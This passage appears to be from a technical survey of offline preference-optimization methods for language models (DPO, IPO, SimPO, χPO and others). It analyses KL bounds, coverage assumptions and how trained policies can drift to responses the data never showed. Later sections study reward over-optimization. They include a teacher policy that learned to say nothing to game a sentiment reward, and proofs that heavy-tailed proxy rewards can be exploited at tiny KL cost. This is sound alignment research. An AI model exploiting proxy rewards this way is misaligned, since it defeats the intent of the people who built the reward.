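This reply therefore defends DPO but not the bound. Stopping early may well keep a policy close to its reference, but how close depends on the learning rate, the number of steps and the network, none of which appears in R/β.

### A penalty on the training pairs

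Near the start of training there is a more direct sense in which these losses hold the policy back. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around a margin of zero:

E[ f(βΔ) ] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · β · E[Δ] + ½ · f″(0) · β² · E[Δ²],

where E averages over the training pairs. Since f′(0) is negative, the middle term favours larger margins. The last term penalizes the squared margin, provided that f curves upwards at zero. For DPO the expansion is

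log 2 − βΔ/2 + β²Δ²/8,

which has its minimum at Δ = 2/β, or 20 when β = 0.1. Early in training, DPO therefore behaves like IPO with a quarter of its β on the original scale. The resemblance fades before the margin gets to 20, because the true logistic loss is still falling there. The hinge loss has no curvature at zero, so it applies no such penalty until the margin reaches its corner at 1/β.

The KL penalty in RLHF is closely related to this squared margin. Draw two responses independently from the current policy and let Δ be the margin between them. Then

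∇KL(π ‖ π_ref) = ¼ · E[ ∇Δ² ],

where the gradient acts on the margin but not on the sampling. (Tang and colleagues print a coefficient of ½, but working through the algebra gives ¼. Their argument does not depend on the constant.) So an offline loss and a KL penalty push against the same quantity. The offline loss measures it on the training pairs, and the KL penalty measures it on the policy's own responses.

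The difference can be large, as with the two earlier policies that have the same DPO loss. The second gives most of its probability to C, a response outside the training data. On the only training pair, A against B, the squared margin is 0.84 for both policies. On pairs sampled from each policy, it averages 0.34 for the first and 7.6 for the second. An offline loss therefore restrains both policies equally, while the KL penalty restrains the second much more.

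Tang and colleagues also give an example in which gradient descent on the offline squared penalty can fail to bring the policy close to the reference. The reference is a mixture of three bell curves, and the policy is the same mixture shifted sideways. With no shift, the KL divergence and the penalty are both zero. But the penalty has other local minima at large shifts, so gradient descent can stop there while the KL divergence is still high. In their summarization runs, the penalty and the KL divergence moved together while the policy was near the reference, but less reliably once it had moved away.

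### KTO, SimPO and other divergences

Some methods, such as Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), change more than the function f. As Raheja and Pochhi describe it, KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each response, rather than pairs, and weights the two kinds of label asymmetrically. It compares a response's log density ratio with a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's current KL divergence from the reference. The baseline sets the level that a good response's log-ratio should exceed and a bad one's should stay below, but doesn't push the divergence down as a KL penalty would. KTO acts on each response separately, so merely changing the difference between two responses can't satisfy its loss. But it sets no finite target for the log-ratio and no limit on the divergence.

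Simple preference optimization (SimPO) removes the reference from the loss. It replaces each log density ratio with the response's log-probability divided by its length, and asks the chosen response to lead by at least a fixed amount γ:

−log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log π(y_c|x) − (β/|y_r|) · log π(y_r|x) − γ ).

Here |y| is the number of tokens. The logistic loss keeps falling after the lead passes γ, so γ doesn't cap the lead, despite being called the "target margin". The loss also doesn't limit how far the policy can move from the starting model. A SimPO policy stays near that model only because training starts there and stops before the policy has moved far.

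The original SLiC is a better case for a bound because it penalizes the forward KL explicitly. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) lists it in the table of methods with a hinge loss that has no reference in the margin, plus a cross-entropy term between the reference and the policy. That term equals the forward KL plus a constant. TYPO, proposed by Hu and colleagues, also adds a forward KL penalty. This penalty is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response that the reference can produce, which rules out the collapse that a single label per pair would otherwise allow. It does little to stop a response that is rare under the reference from becoming common.

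One can also keep DPO's derivation and change the divergence. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Reverse KL*, start from a general penalty, the average of f(u) over the reference's responses, where u is the density ratio and f is now the function that defines the divergence. The loss becomes

−log σ( β f′(u_c) − β f′(u_r) ),

where u_c and u_r are the density ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. For the reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1 and the formula reduces to DPO. For the forward KL it is −1/u, and for the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the two, it is log(2u/(1 + u)). These last two have a ceiling: however probable the chosen response becomes, f′ never exceeds 0 for the forward KL or log 2 for Jensen–Shannon. Beyond some point the loss can fall further only if the rejected response becomes less probable.

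The argument behind R/β works for any of these divergences, since it only compares the optimum with a reference that pays no penalty. At the optimum, the divergence in the objective is at most R/β, but how much this guarantees varies. On Wang and colleagues' scale the Jensen–Shannon divergence can never exceed 2 log 2, or 1.39, so the bound is empty once β is below about 0.7R. The forward KL gives something more useful. Its optimum has density ratios of the form u = β/(λ − r), where the constant λ makes the probabilities sum to one and cannot exceed the highest reward plus β. It follows that

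u ≥ 1/(1 + R/β)

for every response. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, each response keeps at least one eleventh of its reference probability. Under the reverse KL with the same values and two equally likely responses, the worse one keeps about 1/11,000.

All these results assume finite rewards, and deterministic labels violate that assumption. Wang and colleagues' derivation works only if f′ is undefined at zero, for example because it falls to minus infinity there. This condition keeps every probability positive at the optimum and lets the normalizing constant cancel. Hu and colleagues point out that it also lets the loss reach its minimum by driving the rejected response's probability to zero, regardless of the reference policy. The condition excludes the chi-squared divergence, which Huang and colleagues incorporate into a DPO-style loss in a different way.

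In Wang and colleagues' experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue data, reverse KL gave higher accuracy on preferences than forward KL (67.2% versus 54.3%) but less varied outputs (an entropy of 12.25 versus 13.01). Jensen–Shannon came close to reverse KL on both measures. Forward KL's accuracy was not far above chance, so its outputs may have been more varied partly because the model had learned less from the preferences.

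### Squared and logistic losses in a direct comparison

Agarwal and colleagues tested two of these choices together, the loss (squared or logistic) and the margin (with or without the reference). They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model to summarize Reddit posts, starting from a version fine-tuned on human summaries. They used another language model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, to compare the trained policies' summaries with the starting model's.

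The summaries improved at a similar rate at first with either loss. With the logistic loss, their quality peaked after about 2,000 steps and then collapsed, whereas with the squared loss it was maintained. By the end of training, the average margin was about 73 for the logistic loss and 5 for the squared loss. The log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses had fallen in every version, but far more with the logistic loss.

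Agarwal and colleagues explain the difference by the curvature of the losses. They prove a bound on how far a policy with nearly minimal loss can be from a benchmark policy, which minimizes the loss for every possible pair. The bound does not limit the distance from the reference. It is tight when the loss curves strongly around its minimum and the data cover the benchmark's responses well. The squared loss has the same curvature everywhere, but the curvature of the logistic loss, measured in units of βΔ, fell from 0.25 at the start of their run to 0.00066 at the end. By then the loss on a typical pair was about 0.0007, so raising the margin from 73 to infinity would lower the loss by only that amount.

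The raw margins exaggerate the contrast, because the plotted runs used β = 0.1 for the logistic loss and β = 0.5 for the squared loss. If the reported margins come from the same runs, βΔ was 7.3 for the logistic loss and about 2.4 for the squared loss, a ratio of three instead of fifteen. Agarwal and colleagues tried no β above 1. Tang and colleagues tried values up to 100 in their summarization experiments and found that the losses reached similar peak quality, though at different values of β. Together, the two studies suggest that long training does less harm with the squared loss, but not that the squared loss produces a better policy at its peak.

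The squared loss also has a theoretical drawback. Its benchmark coincides with the usual penalized optimum if the probability of winning increases linearly with the difference in reward, an assumption Agarwal and colleagues consider less realistic than the Bradley–Terry model.

Including the reference in the squared loss consistently gave better summaries. Including it in the logistic loss made no visible difference when the summaries were compared with the starting model's. In a direct comparison, the version without the reference was slightly ahead early on, but the version with it won clearly after about 5,000 steps, when both had already collapsed. The final margins, each measured by its own version's definition, were almost equal at 73.2 with the reference and 72.9 without.

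The shapes of the losses may explain this. For any given pair, the reference adds a constant to the margin. That constant determines where training should stop under the squared loss, but it only changes where training starts increasing the margin under the logistic loss.

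## The case that offline training loses the guarantee

Changing the shape of the loss cannot limit the probability that the policy gives to a response that appears in no training pair. Song and colleagues therefore argue that the guaranteed KL bound of R/β holds for training that samples from the policy but not for offline training.

### A response outside the training pairs

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B a probability of almost exactly one half each and a third response, C, the remaining e^−50, or about 2 × 10^−22. The data compare only A and B, and raters prefer each equally often. A second policy halves the probabilities of A and B and raises C's to about one half.

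| Response | Reference probability | New probability | Log density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| C | e^−50 | 0.5 | 49.31 |

A and B have shrunk by the same factor, so the margin is still 0 and the DPO loss is still ln 2, which is its minimum when raters split evenly. The KL divergence has gone from 0 to

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = 0.5 · (−0.69) + 0.5 · 49.31 = 24.3 nats.

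β appears nowhere in this calculation. At β = 0.01 or β = 100, the new policy has exactly the same loss as the reference. The forward KL is only 0.69 nats, because samples from the reference reveal that A and B have lost half their probability but not where it went.

An ordinary 50-token response has a probability of e^−50 if the reference model gives each token a probability of about 0.37. Real training responses are often that improbable too, so the example is too mild in one respect. In a real model, nearly all the probability for a prompt lies on responses outside its preference pair, and a policy can rearrange that probability without changing the probabilities of the training responses.

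*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version. Any policy that minimizes the DPO loss still minimizes it if, for each prompt, we multiply the probabilities of all responses in the data by a common factor that keeps their total below one, and spread the remaining probability over the other responses in any way.

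### An accurate reward on the data

Song and colleagues assume that the DPO policy's implicit reward, including the normalizing term, matches the true reward with a mean squared error of at most ε over responses sampled from the reference. Comparisons alone cannot ensure this because they never fix the absolute level of the reward, so the assumption rules out that limitation as the cause of the failure. Song and colleagues also assume that the true reward is bounded, which rules out the infinite margins of unanimous preferences. Earlier counterexamples had relied on such preferences or on arbitrarily large reward errors.

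Their construction has three responses, and the reference gives positive probability only to the first two. Let the implicit reward of each of those two be too low by √ε. The mean squared error is then exactly ε, as the assumption allows. But lowering an implicit reward by √ε multiplies the response's probability by exp(−√ε/β), so

π(y₁) + π(y₂) = exp(−√ε/β) < 1.

The rest of the probability goes to the third response. Its reference probability is zero, so the KL divergence is infinite and the penalized objective J is minus infinity.

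Any positive reward error leaves some probability for the third response. At β = 0.1, an error of 0.01 leaves 9.5%. If that response had a reference probability of e^−50, as C does, the divergence would be 4.4 nats. A smaller β leaves more probability for the third response, and at β = 0.01 the same error leaves 63%.

For IPO, Song and colleagues make an even stronger assumption, that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss with unlimited data. The minimum fixes the ratio of the first two responses' probabilities, but both can still shrink together and leave the rest for the third response. (The paper gives the log of this ratio as p/β, where p is the probability that the first response wins. Averaging over both orders of the pair gives (2p − 1)/(2β), but the argument works with either value.) IPO's finite target for the margin therefore doesn't prevent this kind of drift.

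The forward KL can be just as large. Song and colleagues consider a response with a reference probability of 1/n⁴ whose implicit reward is too high by n, with no error elsewhere. As n grows, the mean squared error, n²/n⁴ = 1/n², approaches zero, but the forward KL grows roughly as n/β. Suppose n = 10, β = 0.1 and all true rewards are equal, so the optimal policy is the reference itself. The reference produces the response once in 10,000 samples on average, and the mean squared error is only 0.01. Yet the reward error multiplies the odds of that response by e^100, so the trained policy almost always produces it. The forward KL is 90.8 nats and the reverse KL is 9.2.

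Song and colleagues conclude that the usual claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent holds only if the implicit reward is accurate for each individual response. Supervised learning can offer accuracy only on average, over responses like those in the training data.

### What online training keeps

RLHF trains a separate reward model, and Song and colleagues suppose that its outputs always lie between −R′ and R′. They prove that the optimal policy for that reward model satisfies

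KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ 2R′/β.

This is the earlier bound R/β with the range R equal to 2R′. It is more useful in this form because the range is that of a reward model the developer controls. Developers routinely clip or normalize the model's outputs, so they can know R′, whereas they can only guess at the range of the raters' true reward. If the outputs are clipped to between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 20 nats.

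Song and colleagues concede that their counterexample would also defeat RLHF if the reward model could give the third response an unlimited reward. DPO's implicit reward is unbounded. In the 24.3-nat example at β = 0.1, the implicit reward of C is 5 higher than that of A, but rewards clipped to between −1 and 1 can differ by at most 2. With clipped rewards, the RLHF optimum could raise the odds of C against A by a factor of at most e^20, which would leave C with a probability of about 10^−13.

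The proof assumes that reinforcement learning finds the optimum for the reward model, but real training only approximates it. The bound still holds if the policy scores at least as well as the reference on the penalized objective, which a developer can check during online training. A DPO run generates no samples from the policy, so the developer would have to add that check.

The two methods also need different kinds of *coverage*, meaning how well the training responses represent those that a policy may produce. Song and colleagues assume that the training responses come from the reference. *Global coverage* then requires that no policy's density ratio exceed a single constant, C_glo, on any response. Since one possible policy gives the reference's least likely response with probability 1, every response must have a reference probability of at least 1/C_glo. Under this condition, DPO's shortfall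 from the maximum J is at most of order C_glo · √ε. The factor C_glo appears because the reward error is small on average under the reference, while the shortfall depends on the error under the trained and optimal policies.

This guarantee is not useful in practice for a language model. There are about 10^470 responses of 100 tokens, so the least likely has a probability of at most 10^−470, and C_glo is at least 10^470. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) also requires global coverage in its extension to DPO with several references. The forward-KL version requires the ratio of the reference's probability to the policy's to stay above a fixed positive number, which the paper describes as an even stronger condition.

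*Local coverage* limits the density ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of the reference. This weaker condition is enough for RLHF because the bound 2R′/β keeps its policy within that divergence. RLHF's shortfall is then of order √ε times the local constant. This constant is never larger than the global one, but it can still be very large. A policy one nat from the reference can give a probability of 0.1 to a response more than 20,000 times less likely under the reference.

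For the RLHF optimum, the formula for π_r gives a more useful limit, because it implies that no density ratio can exceed exp(2R′/β). With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, that limit is about 5 × 10^8, far below 10^470. The typical reward error would still have to be around a billionth for the bound on the shortfall to be informative. Online training has a clear theoretical advantage in limiting the KL divergence, but the guarantee on quality is weak for both methods. Song and colleagues propose HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty estimated on fresh samples.

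### Whether training finds these policies

The divergence can be infinite only if the reference gives something a probability of zero. Language models compute probabilities with softmax, which makes them all positive, so the divergence is always finite, though it can be very large. If the reference gives each token of a 100-token string a probability of one in a million, a policy that always produces that string has a divergence of about 1,382 nats from the reference.

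A more serious weakness is that the theorems prove that bad policies with low loss exist, but not that gradient descent reaches them when it starts from the reference policy. Song and colleagues say their analysis covers only the statistical side of each method and leaves optimization to other work.

The simplest trainable policy has one adjustable score for each response and makes probabilities proportional to the exponentials of those scores. A gradient step on a pair raises the chosen response's score, lowers the rejected one's by the same amount, and leaves the other scores unchanged. In the 24.3-nat example, A and B start with equal scores. Moving them apart by equal amounts increases the sum of their exponentials, so the probability of C can only fall. Training never approaches the policy that gives C half the probability, even though that policy has the minimum loss.

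Kim and colleagues similarly state a theorem that a response absent from the data keeps its probability after a gradient step. In the simple policy above, only its score stays fixed, and its probability can still change because all the probabilities must add up to one. Suppose the rejected response starts at 0.9, the chosen one at 0.001 and all others at 0.099 together. As training lowers the first and raises the second, the combined probability of the others can rise to 0.62 before it falls. But they all grow by the same factor, here at most about six, so training cannot raise the probability of one rare response relative to the rest of them.

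In a less reassuring simulation, Song and colleagues used DPO to train a policy over 500 responses with no shared features, using comparisons among only half of them. The average probability of the unseen half rose during training. If the run started from a uniform policy, as in their companion experiment, plain gradient descent on a separate score for each response could not have caused that rise. Something else in the setup would have to explain it, such as the optimizer or the way the policy computes its probabilities.

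A real network computes the probabilities of all responses from shared weights rather than separate scores, so a gradient step on one pair also changes the probabilities of many other responses. Kim and colleagues trained a language model for one gradient step on one preference pair. The chosen response gained probability and the rejected one lost some. Unrelated responses barely changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one gained noticeably. Shared weights can therefore shift probability to responses outside the data, and the DPO loss has no term that measures how much.

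### How shared features restore a bound

Sharing can also provide the missing control. Song and colleagues give an example of a log-linear policy with three responses whose features are (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). The reference is uniform, and the data compare only the first two responses. Because the features are evenly spaced along a line, any change in the log-odds of the second response against the first also applies to the third against the second. If the second response's reward is 1 higher than the first's and β = 1, DPO's optimum gives the three responses probabilities of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both training responses become less likely, and the unseen third response, which is the best, gains what they lose. (The reward weights printed in the paper make the third response the worst. The example works if the two weights are exchanged.)

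The policy is only 0.27 nats from the reference. It cannot shift extra probability to the third response, because the comparison between the first two determines all three probabilities.

The same mechanism explains why Nika and colleagues can bound the KL divergence of a DPO policy when Song and colleagues cannot. Nika and colleagues use log-linear policies and cap the length of the weight vector at B, but the cap alone would not exclude the 24.3-nat policy. B would have to be about 25 for the reference to make C so much rarer than A, and the resulting limit of 4B would allow nearly 100 nats.

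Coverage of the features, which enters the bound through the factor Λ_P, excludes that policy. If every response has its own feature, comparing A and B provides no information about C. Controlling C then requires pairs that include it, so the data must again cover every response, as Song and colleagues require. Nika and colleagues also show that the gradient of the DPO loss has no upper limit when a policy can set each probability freely, so the smoothness their proof uses is missing. They acknowledge that in general the KL divergence may have no upper bound.

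The two papers therefore agree that offline data can control unseen responses to the extent that the policy's structure ties them to seen ones and the data cover that structure. Large language models tie responses together to some degree, but the data probably don't cover their structure. A dataset of n pairs covers at most n independent combinations of features, so if there are fewer pairs than features, the data leave at least one combination unconstrained.

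### When the reference favours the rejected response

Yang and colleagues identify a different failure, on the training pairs themselves. They point out that DPO's derivation assumes the RLHF optimum favours every chosen response over its rejected counterpart, and this assumption fails when the reference is poor enough. Suppose the reference makes the rejected response e^20 times as probable as the chosen one, the reward difference is 1 and β = 0.1. The optimum then has a margin of 10, which reduces the DPO loss from 0.69 to 0.31, but the rejected response is still e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable as the chosen one.

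Yang and colleagues use the term "undesirable solution space" for policies that have a positive margin but still make the rejected response more probable than the chosen one. They argue that DPO can get stuck there because its gradient shrinks as the margin grows. In the example, the two responses become equally probable at a margin of 20. By then the factor σ(−βΔ) in the gradient has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, so training slows but does not stop.

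Yang and colleagues go too far in claiming that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under this assumption. Kim and colleagues prove that the RLHF optimum also minimizes the DPO loss under the Bradley–Terry model, whichever response the reference favours. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues accept that the algebra of the derivation holds with or without the assumption. They attribute the difference between the methods to the DPO loss, which always falls as the margin grows. But the margin grows without limit because the labels are unanimous, and this makes DPO differ from RLHF just as much when the reference ranks the responses correctly.

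They find that 45.5% of the pairs in a public dataset violate the assumption, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and β = 0.1. The average reward difference divided by β was only 0.20, while the reference's log-odds between the two responses had a standard deviation of 46.69. The violation rate therefore mostly reflects how often the reference makes the rejected response more probable, which can happen just because the chosen response is longer. The rewards also look too small for the Bradley–Terry scale. At β = 0.1, the average reward difference is 0.02, which corresponds to raters choosing the better response 50.5% of the time.

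Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds to the RLHF objective a bonus for making chosen responses more probable than rejected ones. After an approximation, the loss becomes

−log σ( βΔ − γ · [ 1/π_ref(y_c|x) + 1/π_ref(y_r|x) ] ),

where γ sets the size of the bonus. Taken literally, with γ = 0.25 (the value in their experiments) and two responses of probability e^−50, the subtracted term would be about 2.6 × 10^21. The formula therefore seems usable only with rescaled probabilities, for example averages per token.

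Yang and colleagues tested CPO with deliberately bad references. They made these by fine-tuning the model on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data, then trained on the remaining pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares answers, DPO won 15% to 17% of comparisons and CPO won 24% to 28%, both corrected for length. Staying close to a bad reference hurts performance, and CPO pushes the policy further from it.

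A second version, which the paper does not test, makes this explicit by requiring a minimum lead for the chosen response. In the example with log-odds of −20, a minimum lead of 1 raises the target margin from 10 to about 31. The constraint also applies only to the training pairs, so a CPO policy can still halve the probabilities of A and B and shift the freed probability to C without changing its loss.

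## The case that KL is the wrong distance

Some researchers accept that training keeps the KL divergence within R/β but doubt that this restrains a policy's behaviour. KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so a response that has become 10,000 times as probable counts for only 9.2 nats each time the policy produces it. If the policy produces it one time in ten, it adds less than one nat to the average.

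### The price of a rare behaviour

Sort all responses to a prompt into two types, those that show some behaviour and those that don't. Let q be the reference's probability of the behaviour and p the trained policy's. Grouping responses can only lower a KL divergence, so

KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ),

with equality when training multiplies the probabilities of all responses of the same type by the same factor. Raising a behaviour from one in a million to one in ten therefore costs as little as

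0.1 · ln(100,000) + 0.9 · ln(0.9) = 1.15 − 0.09 = 1.06 nats.

This is the total for the whole response, or about 0.01 nats per token over 100 tokens. The average density ratio over the policy's responses is at least p²/q + (1 − p)²/(1 − q), which here is about 10,000. The table gives the minimum of both measures for a behaviour that ends up in one in ten responses.

| Reference probability | KL divergence (nats) | Average density ratio |
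|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.60 | 101 |
| 1 in a million | 1.06 | 10,001 |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.44 | 10 billion |

The same inequality limits how common any behaviour can become:

p ≤ (KL + ln 2) / ln(1/q).

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound R/β is 10 nats. Under this formula, a one-in-a-million behaviour could rise to 77% of responses (the exact limit is 76%). With an average density ratio of C, the bound is p ≤ √(C · q), so if C were 11, the same behaviour could not exceed 0.33% of responses.

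In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a policy whose architecture prevented it from exceeding a fixed KL budget over a whole 256-token conversation. The policy wrote a teacher's side of the conversation, and the language model Mixtral, which was also the reference, wrote the student's side. The reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. With 10 nats, it did this only part of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, preferred the reference's teaching in 85% of comparisons with the 10-nat policy and 89% with the 20-nat policy.

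Most of the KL divergence came from the first few empty messages. After those, the reference policy gave further empty messages high probability, so continuing to send them added almost no divergence. Under the same limit on total KL divergence, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty messages, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise practitioners to watch the total KL divergence.

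They also doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations (about one in e^10) has such a silent teacher. The policy was within 10 nats of Mixtral, but probably further from the people whose writing Mixtral imitates. An imitator has to assign some probability to simple patterns that it cannot rule out, and reinforcement learning can find and amplify them.

### Density ratios at the optimum

The formula for the optimal policy is more informative than a KL figure alone because it caps every density ratio at exp(R/β), or about 22,000 for R = 1 and β = 0.1. A behaviour with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy can then reach at most 2.2%, whereas a KL of 10 nats would allow 76%. But 22,000 is still a very large factor, and the cap grows exponentially in 1/β.

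Huang and colleagues propose adding a penalty on the *chi-squared divergence*, which is the average density ratio minus one:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ u(y) ] − 1, where u(y) is the density ratio of y.

Their objective subtracts β times the sum of the KL divergence and half the chi-squared divergence. Setting its derivative to zero, as for the KL penalty, shows that the optimum satisfies

r(x, y) = β · ( u(y) + log u(y) ) + a constant for each prompt.

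The density ratios average one over the reference's responses, so at least one response has a ratio no greater than 1. For that response u + log u is at most 1. No other response can have a reward more than R higher, so its u + log u is at most 1 + R/β. If its ratio is above 1, the logarithm is positive, and therefore

u ≤ 1 + R/β.

For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is 11 instead of 22,000, so a one-in-a-million behaviour stays below 11 in a million. The KL divergence of this optimum is at most ln 11, or 2.4 nats. But the new penalty restrains only increases, and under either objective a response can fall to roughly exp(−R/β) of its reference probability.

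### How far a learned reward can be trusted

The case for chi-squared rests on what happens to a reward model's errors when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the error for response y, and suppose that its mean square over the reference's responses is ε. The average error over the trained policy's responses is an average over the reference's responses weighted by u, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

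E_π[ |e| ] = E_{π_ref}[ u · |e| ] ≤ √( E_{π_ref}[u²] · ε ) = √( (1 + χ²) · ε ).

Huang and colleagues prove a version for reward differences, since comparisons reveal nothing else.

No similar formula holds for KL. Suppose the reward model is wrong by 1 on the one-in-a-million behaviour and right everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error on reference samples is 0.001, which looks excellent. After training raises the behaviour's probability to one in ten, the average error is 0.1, a hundred times larger, and the KL divergence from the reference is 1.06 nats. The chi-squared formula gives √(10,001 · 10⁻⁶), which is also 0.1, so it is exact here.

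This makes the chi-squared penalty a form of *pessimism*, the principle of marking down options in proportion to how poorly the data support them. Write C for 1 + χ². For any C,

√(C · ε) ≤ β · C + ε/(4β),

so a penalty of β · C cancels the reward model's possible overestimate, except for a remainder of ε/(4β) that does not depend on the policy. A larger β shrinks the remainder but also penalizes good policies that differ from the reference.

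Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar result without assuming that the reward model is nearly right. They assume only that the proxy reward used in training has a correlation ρ with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. If we measure each gain over the reference in standard deviations of that reward, then

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ].

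If the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the true reward is guaranteed to rise when χ² is below 2.8. In the one-in-a-million example, χ² is 10,000, and the formula guarantees an improvement only if the proxy rises by more than 60 standard deviations. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that the theorem cannot guarantee an improvement in advance, but a developer can compute the right-hand side and check whether it is positive.

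Their test on language models used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 with chi-squared and 16.81 with KL. The reference policy scored 16.37, and a policy trained without any penalty scored 9.16. Using either penalty therefore mattered far more than which one was used. The 0.13 gap between them is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs (0.27), though the chi-squared runs varied less (0.07).

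### A one-line change to DPO

Pure chi-squared regularization does not fit DPO's derivation because its optimum can give a response zero probability. Adding the KL term removes that problem, and any positive weight on it is enough. The remaining steps are the same as for DPO, and the result is χPO, whose loss is

−log σ( β · [ φ(u_c) − φ(u_r) ] ), where φ(u) = u + log u.

DPO uses φ(u) = log u. χPO also clips the quantity inside σ to between −2R and 2R. If the rejected response keeps its reference probability, fitting a reward difference of 1 at β = 0.1 requires DPO to raise the chosen response's probability to 22,000 times its reference value, compared with 8.8 times for χPO.

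Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example that has four possible responses. The version here uses 1,000 preference pairs and β = 0.05. The method is given two reward functions, one of which is correct. They differ only in whether B or C is the best response, and the correct one favors B. B and C are so rare under the reference policy that about 13.5% of datasets contain neither. In those datasets, the two reward functions fit the data equally well, so the method may choose the wrong one.

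| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.994 |
| B | 0.0005 | 1 | 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| C | 0.0005 | 0 | 1 | 0.957 | 0.005 |
| D | 0.499 | 0 | 0 | almost 0 | 0.0003 |

No method could find B from such data, but a cautious one can still prefer A to D. χPO does, and its average true reward is 0.50, compared with 0.25 for the reference policy and 0.02 for DPO, which favors C.

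Tuning β fixes DPO in this example. At β = 0.145, DPO gives A a probability of 94% and earns 0.47. The claim that no β works for DPO depends on a more elaborate construction in the paper's appendix. The simple example still shows how narrow DPO's safe range of β can be.

The general theorem for χPO bounds how far its policy's average reward can fall short of that of any other policy π*. With a suitable β, the shortfall is at most of order √(C*/n), where n is the number of pairs and C* is the average density ratio of π* alone. DPO's guarantee depends on the worst such ratio among all policies it could have learned, which is the coverage problem that Song and colleagues describe.

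### χPO in practice

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using Pythia, a model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged each trained model's summaries against a baseline. The win rates are averages over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
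| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The difference is within the noise in the first row, which is a standard setting for DPO. χPO does better with long training and a small β, where DPO collapses. It also stayed much closer to the reference in KL divergence at the same β, as expected, because it adds a second penalty to the one DPO implies. The comparison fixes β rather than the KL divergence, so it cannot separate the benefit of a better distance from the benefit of more regularization.

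χPO's theory also relies on an assumption that does much of the work. Recall the policy that halves the probabilities of both training responses and gives the rest to an unseen response with a reference probability of e^−50. Both training responses have a density ratio of 0.5, so φ is the same for both and the χPO loss doesn't change either. Like DPO, χPO looks only at the training pairs, and so does its clipping.

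The theorem excludes such a policy by assuming that, under every policy the method could learn, the implicit rewards of any two responses differ by at most a fixed amount. Under the drifting policy at β = 0.1, they differ by about 2.6 × 10^20. Huang and colleagues reply that policies violating the assumption can be discarded without loss because the optimum they aim for satisfies it, though they concede that this may be hard in practice. For DPO, discarding those policies would still leave density ratios of up to exp(R/β), because the KL optimum can have them.

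The guarantee also has more familiar conditions. The policy class must contain the optimum, and the raters must follow the Bradley–Terry model. The paper proves that no offline method can have a guarantee of this kind when preferences can run in cycles. The best β depends on C*, which nobody knows beforehand.

The training responses must also come from the reference, and in many public datasets they don't. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) tested that condition with three responses, the best of which made up 93% of the training data. χPO beat DPO when the reference matched the data, but it failed when the reference gave the best response a probability of 0.00025. χPO treated that response as poorly supported because it was rare under the reference, even though it was common in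 the data.

Barla and colleagues propose PEPO, which trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and favours responses that have a high probability under all of them. They compared it with χPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset with responses from many models, including GPT-4, and scored each method at its best epoch by its win rate against the starting model. On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's win rate was 76.1% and χPO's was 70.7%. On a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the rates were 87.2% and 82.8%. χPO therefore improved both models a good deal outside the conditions of its theorem, though each result comes from one random seed and PEPO's designers ran the test.

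### When extreme rewards are not rare enough

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) argue that the KL penalty can fail even at divergences close to zero, where it might seem safest. They prove that if a learned reward is *heavy-tailed* over the reference's responses, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

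The proof picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. The average reward rises by at least about c, since a fraction c/t of responses now score more than t. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log( 1/P(reward > t) ).

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost tends to zero as t increases.

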